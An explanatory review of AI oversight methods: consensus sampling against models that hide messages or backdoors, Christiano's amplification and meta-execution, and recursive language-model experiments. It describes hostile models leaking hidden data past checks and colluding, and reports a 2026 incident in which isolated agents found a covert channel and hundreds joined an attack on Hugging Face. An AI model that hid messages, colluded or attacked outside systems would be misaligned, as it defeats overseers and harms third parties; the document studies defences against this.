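Checkers, filters and good copies all have to recognise a bad answer, but some bad answers look normal. A model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture, a technique called *steganography*, or plant a weakness in a long program, and some methods of doing this provably resist detection by inspection. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses how likely each model was to produce an output, rather than judging the output itself.

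Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. If one model hides a message in its output, that output will usually be much more probable under that model than under the others. An output that several models would produce with similar probability is safer, because an honest model could well have written it.

The algorithm takes k sources, a number s of sources that the user believes to be safe, and a number of rounds R. It doesn't know which sources are the safe ones. It works as follows:

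1. Repeat the next two steps up to R times.
2. Pick one of the k sources at random and draw an output y from it.
3. Look up the probability that each source gives to y. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and return y with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If R rounds pass without an accepted output, return nothing.

The last step is *abstention*. The ratio in step 3 is never above 1, because the s smallest numbers can't have a higher average than the whole set. It is close to 1 when the sources agree about y and close to 0 when only a few of them would produce it.

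For example, suppose there are three sources, two of them safe, and three possible outputs: a, b and an unsafe one. The third source always produces the unsafe output.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | Average of all three | Average of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| unsafe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

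The algorithm draws the unsafe output a third of the time but never accepts it, so its risk is zero. A single round returns a with probability 0.25, b with probability 0.20 and nothing with probability 0.55. With R = 5, the algorithm abstains with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Returning the output of a randomly chosen source would be unsafe a third of the time.

The general guarantee is that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest sources:

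risk ≤ R × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₛ) / s,

where r₁ to rₛ are the s lowest probabilities, among the k sources, of producing an unsafe output. The proof is short. In one round, the chance of returning y is the chance of drawing it, which is the average of all k probabilities, multiplied by the ratio in step 3. The average of all k cancels out, leaving the average of the s smallest. That can't be higher than the average over any particular s sources, including the safe ones. So the risk in a single round is at most the average risk of the safe sources, and R rounds can multiply it by at most R. The proof works for any set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" beforehand.

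If the two safe sources in the example each had a 1% chance of producing the unsafe output, taken in equal parts from b, the guarantee would allow a risk of 5%. The actual risk would be about 2.1%, which is lower than the 34% risk of a source picked at random but higher than the 1% risk of either safe source alone. Reliability amplification is meant to make a group safer than its good members, while consensus sampling guarantees only that the group won't be much worse than they are. The user sets the trade-off between risk and abstention by choosing R, the number of rounds. With one round, the risk is 1%, but the algorithm abstains more than half the time.

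R also limits how much information a hostile source can leak. Kalai and colleagues prove that the source can influence an answer by at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.6 bits for five rounds. A hidden twenty-digit number is 67 bits long, so leaking all of it would take at least 26 answers. But the limit applies to each answer separately, so a patient adversary could collect a little from each.

The guarantee depends on having s safe sources. Suppose the second source in the example, like the third, now produces only the unsafe output, while the user keeps s at 2. The two smallest probabilities are now both zero for a and for b. For the unsafe output they are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The algorithm can no longer return anything safe, and over five rounds it returns the unsafe output with probability 0.97. Picking a source at random would return it only two thirds of the time. A method that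 rewards agreement favours hostile sources when they outnumber the safe ones and agree with each other.

### Overlap and access to probabilities

The safe sources must also *overlap*, meaning they give substantial probability to the same outputs. The overlap of two sources is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. For p₁ and p₂ it is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. With two safe sources out of three, the probability of abstention after R rounds is at most (1 − overlap/2)ᴿ. An overlap of 0.2 gives 0.9ᴿ, so it takes 22 rounds to guarantee that this probability is below 10%, and the risk bound grows with every round. With no overlap, the algorithm may abstain every time.

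The same problem arises with Christiano's 99 good answers. Two honest models can each write a good essay on the same subject, with almost no chance of writing the same one. Small differences in wording accumulate, so the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the text. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found little overlap even between models trained in the same way. The method is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small trusted model write the text with short hints from the larger ones. This would make the outputs more similar, but they leave it to future work.

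The method also requires the probability that each source assigns to an output another source wrote. A service that returns only text doesn't supply this. If a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to that answer, and nobody can compute that sum directly.

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on images. For each of 30 prompts, two sources generated ordinary pictures and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in its picture. The algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The test was also easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source gave probability zero to every picture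 but its own. Kalai and colleagues present the test as a check that the mechanism works, and it does not address the overlap problem.

They expect the method to work better against *backdoors* than against *jailbreaks*. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model, and an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the sources to defeat the method. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Some jailbreaks work on many models at once, which may leave fewer than s safe sources for that prompt.

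### A variant that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but records the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it takes the outputs that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them. It scores each one by adding up the probabilities from the k − s sources that assign it the highest probability, then returns the output with the highest score.

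This adds a second term to the risk, equal to the probability that all R rounds fail times the probability that the fallback then returns something unsafe. The paper argues that the first factor becomes negligible as R grows. That is true when the sources overlap well, but when they hardly overlap, nearly every question reaches the fallback and the guarantee provides little assurance. The questions that reach the fallback are those on which the original algorithm would have abstained.

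The fallback raises the risk even in the example with three sources. It is used 5% of the time, after five outputs have been rejected. If at least four of those were the unsafe output, it is among the two outputs that the fallback compares. The fallback then chooses it, because the third source gives it probability 1 and no source gives a or b more than 0.6. This happens in about 35% of the cases that reach the fallback, so the overall risk rises from zero to about 1.7%.

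The paper compares the two methods on simulated sources, built from the output probabilities of small Qwen models. It reports a fivefold improvement in the "safe rate", the share of runs that end with an answer from a safe source. Abstentions count against this rate. The share of runs that ended with an answer from a hostile source follows by subtraction:

| Sources | Method | From a safe source | From a hostile source | No answer |
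|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile minority | Original | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Hostile minority | Variant | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half hostile | Original | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half hostile | Variant | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Hostile sources collude | Original | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Hostile sources collude | Variant | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The variant returned far more safe answers, but also about twice as many answers from hostile sources. The original is better for a user who can pass unanswered questions to a person. The variant makes more sense where no answer is as bad as a wrong one. When hostile sources collude, the original is of little use to anyone, because it gives few answers and most of them come from those sources.

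*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also describes a way to learn from failures. If an answer later turns out to be unsafe, the system excludes the source that gave it the highest probability from similar questions in future. In the simulations, about 90% of the sources identified this way were hostile.

### Do copies fail independently?

Christiano's figure of 3ε² assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose instead that ε is 1% and that a tenth of each copy's failures have a cause that affects all three copies at once. Even with perfect recognition, the risk can't fall below 0.1%. Adding the independent failures brings it to about 0.12%, four times the 0.03% that Christiano's formula gives, and more copies can't remove the shared part. The correlation measured between ordinary mistakes has the same effect on a vote.

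An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 suggests that agents can share serious misbehaviour too. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them then joined a single attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. If each agent had joined independently with a probability of 1%, about 12 would have taken part.

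OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only 1,200 used the shared channel, so 700 out of 1,200 isn't the failure rate of an average agent. It does rule out that the agents in contact with each other failed independently.

Besides sharing the channel, many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they had the same reason to look for a way around the rules. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title the next day, adds that one internal OpenAI model was the main one involved and that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. So most of the agents were copies in Christiano's sense, with the same weights and similar circumstances.

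The incident involved two kinds of dependence, which call for different remedies. Copies with the same weights may respond alike to the same situation even if they never communicate. Using models from different developers should reduce this, though Liu found that such models still tend to make ordinary errors on the same questions. Copies that communicate can also recruit one another, which better isolation would prevent. But isolation conflicts with Christiano's procedure, in which the copies must talk to recognise a bad proposal and agree on a good one. Watts and Sokol's checkers avoid this conflict by reading only the answer and voting separately, but they can't build the shared plan that a long series of decisions requires.

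## How can a meta-agent answer a question that no sub-agent can answer?

Voting and consensus sampling can only return answers that the sub-agents already produce. In Christiano's salt and sugar example, a person got further by asking smaller questions. Christiano wanted to know how far this method can go, especially if the one asking the questions is no cleverer than the one answering them.

### From an agent to a better agent

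Capability amplification is the problem of finding a procedure, A⁺, that does better than a given agent A. The procedure can use many copies of A, a person's thinking and any other tools, within a time limit.

Christiano calls an agent C *reachable* from A if a chain of one or more steps leads from A to C, with each agent no better than the amplified version of the one before. Many small improvements can therefore add up to a large one. An *obstruction* divides all agents into a lower and a higher group so that amplifying a lower agent never gives a result as good as any higher agent. Finding an obstruction would show where a method of amplification stops working.

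For the case where a person does the coordinating, Christiano and colleagues write the combined system as Amplify^H(X), where H is the person and X is the current model. It answers a question Q as follows:

1. H chooses a sub-question Q₁ that would help with Q.
2. A copy of X answers it, giving A₁ = X(Q₁).
3. H reads A₁ and chooses the next sub-question, and this continues until H has asked k of them.
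4. H writes the final answer to Q from the k replies.

One example is a choice between two designs for a public transport system. H could ask separately how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong. Each of these questions splits further. Cost, for instance, covers construction, maintenance and disruption during the building work, and a copy of X can estimate construction costs by finding comparable projects. H then has to decide how much money a shorter wait is worth. No reply from X settles that, so H's values enter the answer when H combines the parts.

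The scheme assumes that H can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues argue that this assumption is weaker than it seems. The team doesn't have to be efficient, and it would be enough for ten copies together to do 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another, and H doesn't have to manage their careers or rivalries. Even so, a gain isn't guaranteed. Tran and Kiela found that teams that split linked questions generally did worse than a single agent with the same budget. Amplification allows the team a much larger budget, so this result shows that splitting can be wasteful but doesn't rule out that it can help.

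### Helpers with helpers of their own

In Amplify^H(X), only the person has helpers. *HCH*, which Christiano described in January 2016, removes this limit. A person called Hugh can ask questions of a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the same machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came up with the name, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

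Under some technical assumptions, Christiano expects repeated amplification to converge on something very similar to HCH. If the starting agent does nothing, amplifying it once gives a person working alone. Amplifying again gives a person who can consult people working alone. Each further round adds a layer, so the number of people grows quickly. If everyone asks ten questions, a tree with ten layers of helpers below Hugh contains about 11 billion copies of him.

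Christiano proposed this as a definition, and nobody could run it. He considered it the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", but admitted that it had plenty of problems. One is that any real version needs a machine that predicts Hugh, and the whole tree can't be more capable than that predictor. Some readers also see no reason to expect HCH to match one person thinking for a very long time, because every copy of Hugh starts afresh instead of building up an understanding of the problem over years, as a person would.

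*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formally defines the same structure for language models. While working, a model can write a sub-question between two special markers. It then pauses while a new instance of the model answers the sub-question without access to the rest of the first instance's text. The first instance receives only the answer and continues from there. The new instance can call further instances in the same way. If any of them never returns an answer, the whole computation has no result.

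### Meta-execution

In HCH, a question still has to be short enough for Hugh to read. Christiano's more detailed proposal, *meta-execution*, is meant for questions and answers of any size. It uses *messages*, pieces of text that can contain pointers to other messages or to agents. A pointer is a label for something the reader hasn't looked at yet. "What is the largest number in [green]?" is a complete message even if [green] stands for a list of a million numbers.

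A large object can be stored as a tree of short messages, each pointing to the ones below it. An agent working on the tree sees only the top message at first. It has four operations:

- It can look, which means following a pointer to see another message.
- It can spawn a new agent and receive a pointer to it.
- It can ask an agent something by sending it a message, which may contain pointers, and it then sees the reply.
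- It can reply, which ends its own work and sends an answer to whoever asked.

The first message is something like "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?", where the user's question is behind the pointer [blue]. The agents can therefore divide even the work of reading and understanding the question among themselves. The final answer may also be too large for one agent to see, so the system extracts it with small questions, asking for the first character, then for the string that is left when that character is removed, and so on. If necessary, these can be reduced to yes-or-no questions.

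Messages and agents never change once created. If an agent asks another to sort the list [purple], it gets back a pointer to a new list, [black], and [purple] stays as it was. When agent A answers a question, the asker receives a pointer to A′, a version of A that remembers the exchange. The original A, without that memory, is still available. Christiano chose this design because an agent that could alter a shared object would need to know what every other agent was using it for. If nothing changes, an agent only needs to know what an accurate and helpful reply would be.

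The first agent gets a budget of, say, a billion operations so that the process can't run forever. Viewing an object or sending a message uses one operation. An agent that asks a question must also give the recipient part of its budget, and the recipient can return what it doesn't use. An agent with no budget left has to reply immediately, although its reply can be a request for more.

### The largest of eight numbers

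Suppose an agent can compare two numbers but can't handle more than two at a time, and the question is which of eight numbers is largest. The list is stored as a tree. The top message points to two halves, each half points to two pairs, and each pair points to two numbers.

The first agent looks at the top message and asks two copies of itself for the largest number in each half of the list. Each of those asks two more copies about its pairs. Each of the four copies at the bottom looks at its two numbers, compares them and replies with a pointer to the larger one. The two copies above them compare the numbers they get back, and the first agent compares the last two. This takes seven comparisons over three rounds (four, then two, then one). If spawning and replying aren't counted, it takes 27 operations: seven looks at lists, fourteen looks at numbers and six questions.

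If each comparison has a 1% chance of going wrong, the true maximum reaches the top with probability 0.99³, or about 0.97, because it takes part in only three of the seven comparisons. Mistakes in the other four don't affect the result.

A vote could also find the largest number, but much less efficiently. Suppose every copy picks two of the eight numbers at random and reports the larger one, this time without errors. The largest number gets 25% of the votes on average, because every copy that picks it reports it. The second-largest gets 21%. With percentages this close, it takes about 1,300 copies for the largest number to win 97% of the time.

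The vote works here only because some of the copies give the right answer. If the question is instead the sum of eight positive numbers, and each copy can add only two of them, no copy gives the right total, so no vote can return it, however many copies take part. The tree of seven agents can still find it in three rounds, but all seven additions now have to be correct, which has a probability of 0.99⁷, or about 0.93.

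Voting can only select an answer that some sub-agent already gives, while decomposition can produce a new one. A model that reads all the answers can also write a new one, but only from what the sub-agents have written. Voting still counts as amplification in the broad sense.

The example assumes that an agent thinks of halving the list. An agent that can compare two numbers but would never think of this can't get started, even with unlimited copies of itself.

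### Making attacks harder to find

Decomposition also changes how much of the input each copy sees. Christiano calls a series of messages an attack if it makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. Security amplification aims to build a group for which the simplest attack is more complex than the simplest attack on any one member.

Suppose we can measure how complex a query is, and that the group can keep breaking a query into simpler ones until it reaches basic queries, of complexity k₀ or less, which it can't split further. Suppose also that the simplest attack on a single agent has complexity kₐ, which is greater than k₀. The group can then break any query of complexity kₐ into pieces simpler than kₐ. None of these pieces can be an attack, so an attack on the group has to be more complex than the simplest attack on one agent. A group whose members are themselves groups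 should be even harder to attack.

Christiano lists what somebody would have to provide for this to work:

1. a procedure for breaking queries down;
2. a suitable definition of complexity;
3. an argument that every query above k₀ breaks into strictly simpler pieces;
4. an argument that every query below k₀ is safe;
5. an argument that the group behaves cooperatively as long as all its members do.

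Meta-execution is his candidate for the procedure. To define complexity, he imagines a person who makes up random queries in various ways. If µ(Q) is the probability that the person makes up query Q, the complexity of Q is −log µ(Q), so unlikely queries count as complex. Half the time, the person thinks of a random query and then picks one of the sub-queries that would come up in answering it. This makes a sub-query more likely if many queries lead to it. For example, "When did [a] happen?" comes up in answering both whether [a] caused the Great Depression and whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

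If every query has 16 sub-queries, a sub-query has at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the queries that lead to it. When 64 equally likely queries lead to it, it is at least twice as probable as any one of them, and so at least one bit simpler. With fewer than 32 such queries, this argument can't show that it is simpler. Each sub-query therefore has to leave out about five bits of information about the original query. Christiano is sure that this isn't the right definition and expects a better one exists.

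People could partly check by experiment whether simple queries are safe. Christiano estimates that ten people, each inventing a query every 30 seconds, would produce about two million a year. He thinks they would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often by looking for them deliberately as by sampling queries at random. This would make it feasible to test whether 10⁸ random queries are likely to include an attack. He would feel fairly safe relying on 10⁸ random queries containing no attack, but fairly unsafe relying on the same for 10³⁰.

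One of his examples is an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". An attacker can trigger the failure by putting the phrase into the input. In meta-execution, however, no agent needs to read the whole phrase. One agent sees "the sentence with list of words [x]", others look at one word each, and others work with pointers to what the words mean. The attacker now has to get the agents to write the phrase to one another, and the agents can make this less likely by varying their wording at random.

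Misleading arguments are harder to deal with, because somebody eventually has to judge them. Christiano suggests judging them in pieces. One agent decides whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], and another decides whether that sequence of steps should convince anybody. He concedes that a bad argument might be convincing at every level, which would be an obstruction. In a later note, he said it had become clear that meta-execution can't achieve security amplification on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

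Donovan, a commenter on the proposal, asked whether starting from the user's question and splitting it mainly adds capability, while starting from "What should the agent do next?" mainly adds security. The solitaire example supports this reading, since the protection depends on no agent receiving the full input.

### Can good members make a bad group?

The last item on Christiano's list has drawn the most doubt. Critics object that he is proposing to build a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, which won't necessarily make the bureaucracy itself behave well. Christiano agrees that it won't necessarily do so, and describes two ways it could go wrong.

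The first is that some ideas or habits spread through the group because they are good at spreading. Over time, this selection could produce patterns that steer the group towards goals of their own. He hopes that security and reliability amplification, applied to whole groups, can deal with this.

The second is that the group may build something dangerous out of harmless steps. One agent asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. Another asks what behaviour would be best according to that description. Both questions are sensible, but together they lead the group to pursue a possibly flawed description as far as it can. Christiano says that being sensible wouldn't be enough, and that the people involved would have to understand what kinds of optimisation are dangerous and avoid them. Nobody had that understanding when he wrote, so his list is incomplete even by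 his own account.

Yudkowsky developed the objection in a 2018 critique, which includes Christiano's replies. He compares the scheme to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. To people outside, the room appears to understand the language, but the man can't use it to order the food he likes because he doesn't know what the characters mean. Yudkowsky argues that well-meaning agents similarly can't guide a computation that none of them understands.

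He imagines agents that each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on second derivatives, when none of them has time to learn calculus. If the group succeeded, its members would have to carry out steps whose purpose they couldn't understand, and their good intentions would no longer determine the result.

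Christiano answers that he never relied on the claim that a system of good parts is good. In his view, systems go wrong because of specific optimisation pressures. He wants to start with weak agents that are free of harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. On capability, he thinks the two of them disagree about how far thinking can be divided up, and that experiments on simpler tasks could settle this. He expected he could divide tasks that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation.

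This prediction doesn't explain how the one-day agents would proceed. Christiano had raised a similar case in 2016, in which people who have never encountered calculus, and who work for a day each, have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Understanding of the theory would have to be spread over many people, none of whom understood it individually, and they would still have to write correct sentences about it. He called this a hard problem and offered no solution.

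Yudkowsky also doubts that running an agent for longer always helps. He imagines a neural network that plays the board game Go and whose moves improve with longer runs, but only up to a point. Training a second network to imitate the first one's long runs would bring no improvement beyond that point, because the training uses no outside score of which moves are better. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he believes that people who think for long enough reach good enough answers.

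Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about the step in which a model learns to imitate the group. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would have no hidden behavior of this kind, but Yudkowsky thinks that only a system already powerful enough to be dangerous could imitate a person that well. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't realistic. He would instead use amplification to produce a smarter overseer, which would examine how the weaker model reaches its decisions. He called Yudkowsky's points "legitimate difficulties", but thought that other approaches to alignment faced most of them too.

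### Tasks that resist splitting

Some abilities don't seem to divide into parts that a person could delegate. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has commented on much of Christiano's work, suggested translation as an example. People who grow up with two languages can translate a sentence without being able to explain how they do it. If the system splits the sentence so that no agent reads all of it, the translation will get worse.

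Christiano would split the task anyway and accept the loss. After enough rounds, he says, the agents might know no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He is more concerned with whether such limited agents, each able to respond only to, say, the billion most common queries, would still be *universal*, meaning that enough of them together could become arbitrarily smart. If so, they could relearn French from outside sources, such as books and experts. Otherwise, the group would get stuck at some level no matter how many copies were added.

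He also gives an example where the limit can be proved. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function f. The person hears a sequence of bits, one per second, and can then say whether f of that sequence is 0 or 1. Nobody can learn f any other way. If the person can work for only N seconds at a time, no number of copies can determine f for a sequence of N + 1 bits, because no copy hears the whole sequence. This doesn't matter if f is only noise, but if f contains, for example, an unexplained skill at making predictions, a competitor with that skill may outperform the group.

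### Experiments with people

Whether enough real tasks can be split is partly an empirical question. Ought, a research organisation, did much of the early work. Its *Factored Cognition* defines its subject as breaking down sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". *Progress update* (2018), also from Ought, describes two apps for testing this with human participants. Mosaic arranges the work as a tree of questions and sub-questions, while Relay lets participants divide the work however they like.

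In the Relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before a newcomer took over. They started 40 problems and solved four. The organisers thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so the method looks inefficient. But the time was unevenly spread, and 15 of the problems had no more than five players each. The players were also inexperienced, and nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone.

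The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. One participant recalled making the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole problem. At other times, reading the existing notes took the full ten minutes. This supports the idea behind decomposition, but also shows that somebody has to spend time preparing the pieces.

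Relay players could see everything that earlier players had written, whereas a participant in Mosaic sees only one sub-question. In 2019, Ought used the tree format mainly to evaluate answers rather than produce them. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* reports that participants could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones by finding an implausible step in the argument for a false claim. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps. Christiano's defence against misleading arguments requires this kind of judgement at many levels. Ought expected larger trees, more kinds of evidence and better instructions to improve the results.

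### Language models that call themselves

Language models made larger trees practical. In an early test, EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* used decomposition to get GPT-3 to do toy arithmetic tasks it otherwise couldn't do. But many models failed at arithmetic then, and people already knew how to break the tasks down.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that closely resembles meta-execution. It stores the user's text as a variable in a programming environment. The main model receives only the text's length, its first few words and instructions for accessing the rest. It then writes short programs that display parts of the text, split it up and send the pieces to other model calls, using loops to make as many calls as needed. The results go into new variables, so the main model never has to read them all. When it stores something in a variable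 called "Final", the system returns that as the answer. Variables serve the same purpose as Christiano's pointers, although a program can overwrite them.

The number of layers is adjustable. With one layer, the main model can call ordinary models, and with two or three, the models it calls can also call models. The table shows results for two tasks based on a long list of short questions, each of which belongs to an unstated category. In OOLONG, the model answers questions about totals, such as which category is more common. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find every pair of entries that meets some condition, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. The OOLONG-Pairs score combines the share of the model's pairs that are correct with the share of all correct pairs that it finds.

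| System | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Programming environment, no sub-agents | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One layer of sub-agents | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two layers | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three layers | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5's score on the pairs test rose from 0.1 to 76.0, the clearest case here of a system doing what a single call can't, even though the sub-agents were the smaller GPT-5-mini. The average cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.39. But more than half of the gain came from letting GPT-5 store the text and run programs on it, without any sub-agents. The three layers of sub-agents added another 32 points. The test has only 20 questions, so the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain.

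For Qwen3-Coder, one layer helped on both tasks, but a second layer made its results worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to mistakes in the programs it wrote. With more layers, the sub-agents write programs too, and their mistakes add to those of the main model. But on questions that required searching a thousand documents, a second layer raised Qwen3-Coder's score from 44.7 to 68.0.

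Another of their tests concerns who thinks of the plan. The problems in LongCoT-mini consist of many sub-problems that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% with one layer of sub-agents. When the researchers added hints on how to decompose the problems, it solved 65.6%.

| GPT-5.2 | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
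| Alone | 26.0% | 37.0% | 40.4% | 53.6% | 36.6% |
| With sub-agents | 5.6% | 50.0% | 11.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% |
| With sub-agents and hints | 32.0% | 52.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

In chess and logic, the model mostly managed without help. In mathematics and computer science, it did much worse when it divided the work its own way than when it didn't divide it at all, but with hints it did better than without dividing. The sub-agents could evidently do their parts once the main model knew what to ask them. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may plan better, but the result matches the salt example, in which a person supplied the plan.

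*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the experiments with other models. DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 both found a fact hidden in a long text every time when they read the text themselves. DeepSeek found it 85% of the time with one layer of sub-agents and 70% with two, while Kimi found it 90% of the time with either. DeepSeek's average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to almost six minutes. On OOLONG, Kimi scored 86.6 alone, 60.0 with one layer and 55.0 with two. A model that can already do a task may therefore lose accuracy when it is made to delegate.

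Wang also reports that one layer raised DeepSeek's OOLONG score from 0 to 42.1, but this is weak evidence of greater capability. According to Wang's notes, DeepSeek had found answers when working alone but got no credit because it wrote them in the wrong format. Wang ran each condition only once, on 20 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### What a sub-agent is better off not seeing

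In all these systems, a sub-agent works without most of the context. This is necessary when texts are long, but it can also be an advantage. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a model on the same step-by-step calculations. One model read everything written so far, and the other read only the current sub-problem. For example, to calculate add(square(double(2)), 1), the second model would open a separate workspace for square(double(2)) and return only the result, 16.

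On new problems like those in training, the second model needed fewer examples, but the first caught up given enough data. On calculations only somewhat longer than those in training, the first model's accuracy collapsed, while the second stayed accurate on much longer ones. The first model had learned shortcuts. For example, it could learn to copy the result of an inner step if that result happened to equal the final answer in all the training examples. The second model couldn't learn this shortcut because it never saw the inner workings.

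Yang and colleagues prove that a model that reads everything can represent the correct rule with only slightly more machinery. A learner that prefers simple rules may still choose the shortcut, which is simpler and fits the training examples equally well. A trained model can therefore fall short of the ideal reader in Tran and Kiela's argument. The result also gives some support to Christiano's hope that agents who see less are harder to mislead, although nobody in these experiments tried to mislead them.

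Isolation helps only if the sub-question contains everything needed to answer it. In one of Wang's two-layer tests, DeepSeek was asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in a text. It ignored the text and answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

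## Should the agents vote at every step or only at the end?

When a sub-agent misreads its question, as DeepSeek did with the magic numbers, the mistake carries over into every later step that uses its reply. Suppose a task has N steps, each step goes wrong with probability ε independently of the others, and one wrong step spoils the result. The whole task then fails with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

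Ten steps with a 10% error rate fail 65% of the time, and a thousand steps with a 0.1% error rate fail 63% of the time. Some tasks can still succeed when some steps go wrong. Finding the largest of eight numbers, for example, takes seven comparisons, but only three of them matter.

How much voting helps depends on when the agents vote. Suppose three agents each work through the ten-step task alone, with a 10% error rate per step. Each finishes without an error 35% of the time, and a vote at the end has a correct majority only 28% of the time. If the agents instead vote after every step and all continue from the winning answer, each step is right 97.2% of the time and all ten are right 75% of the time. Both methods take thirty steps of work.

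In real systems, an error can pass through several steps before anyone could notice it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs and reports a median of five recorded hops between the original error and its first symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief about the task and sent it to another, and the system then acted on it. 90% of the runs of one system, Magentic-One, contained unused evidence against the error. A check at the end comes too late to save the work built on such an error.

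### Balancing capability and reliability

Christiano's remedy in 2016 was to alternate splitting questions with approval voting among copies. Splitting adds capability but multiplies the failure rate, while voting lowers the failure rate at some cost in capability. The alternation makes progress only if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

One round of splitting adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′. One round of voting reduces capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Logarithms appear because changes in the failure rate multiply from round to round, while changes in capability add up.

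For example, if splitting multiplies the failure rate by eight and each round of voting halves it, three rounds of voting return it to its original level. If splitting adds five units of capability and each round of voting removes one, the full cycle gains two units. If each round removes two, the cycle loses one unit, and repeating it makes the agent steadily weaker. There is no agreed unit of capability, so in practice designers can use the condition to see what to compare, but they can't calculate whether it holds.

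Christiano considered the condition quite plausible but far from certain. It is easiest to meet if good copies always recognise each other's proposals, because a vote then turns a failure rate of ε into about 3ε². Suppose that recovering the capability lost in one vote takes enough splitting to multiply the failure rate by 100. If an agent starts with one failure in a million decisions, splitting raises the rate to one in ten thousand, and the vote then lowers it to about three in a hundred million. If it starts with one in a thousand, splitting raises the rate to one in ten, and the vote lowers it only to about 3%, which is worse than before. So even with perfect recognition, splitting and voting together reduce failures only if the starting agent is reliable enough.

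### One move per agent

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested voting at every step on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so twenty disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, language models working alone usually managed five or six disks and failed beyond that.

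Their system, MAKER, gives each agent a single move to make:

1. An agent receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It replies with the next move and the new position.
2. A program discards the reply if it is too long or in the wrong format.
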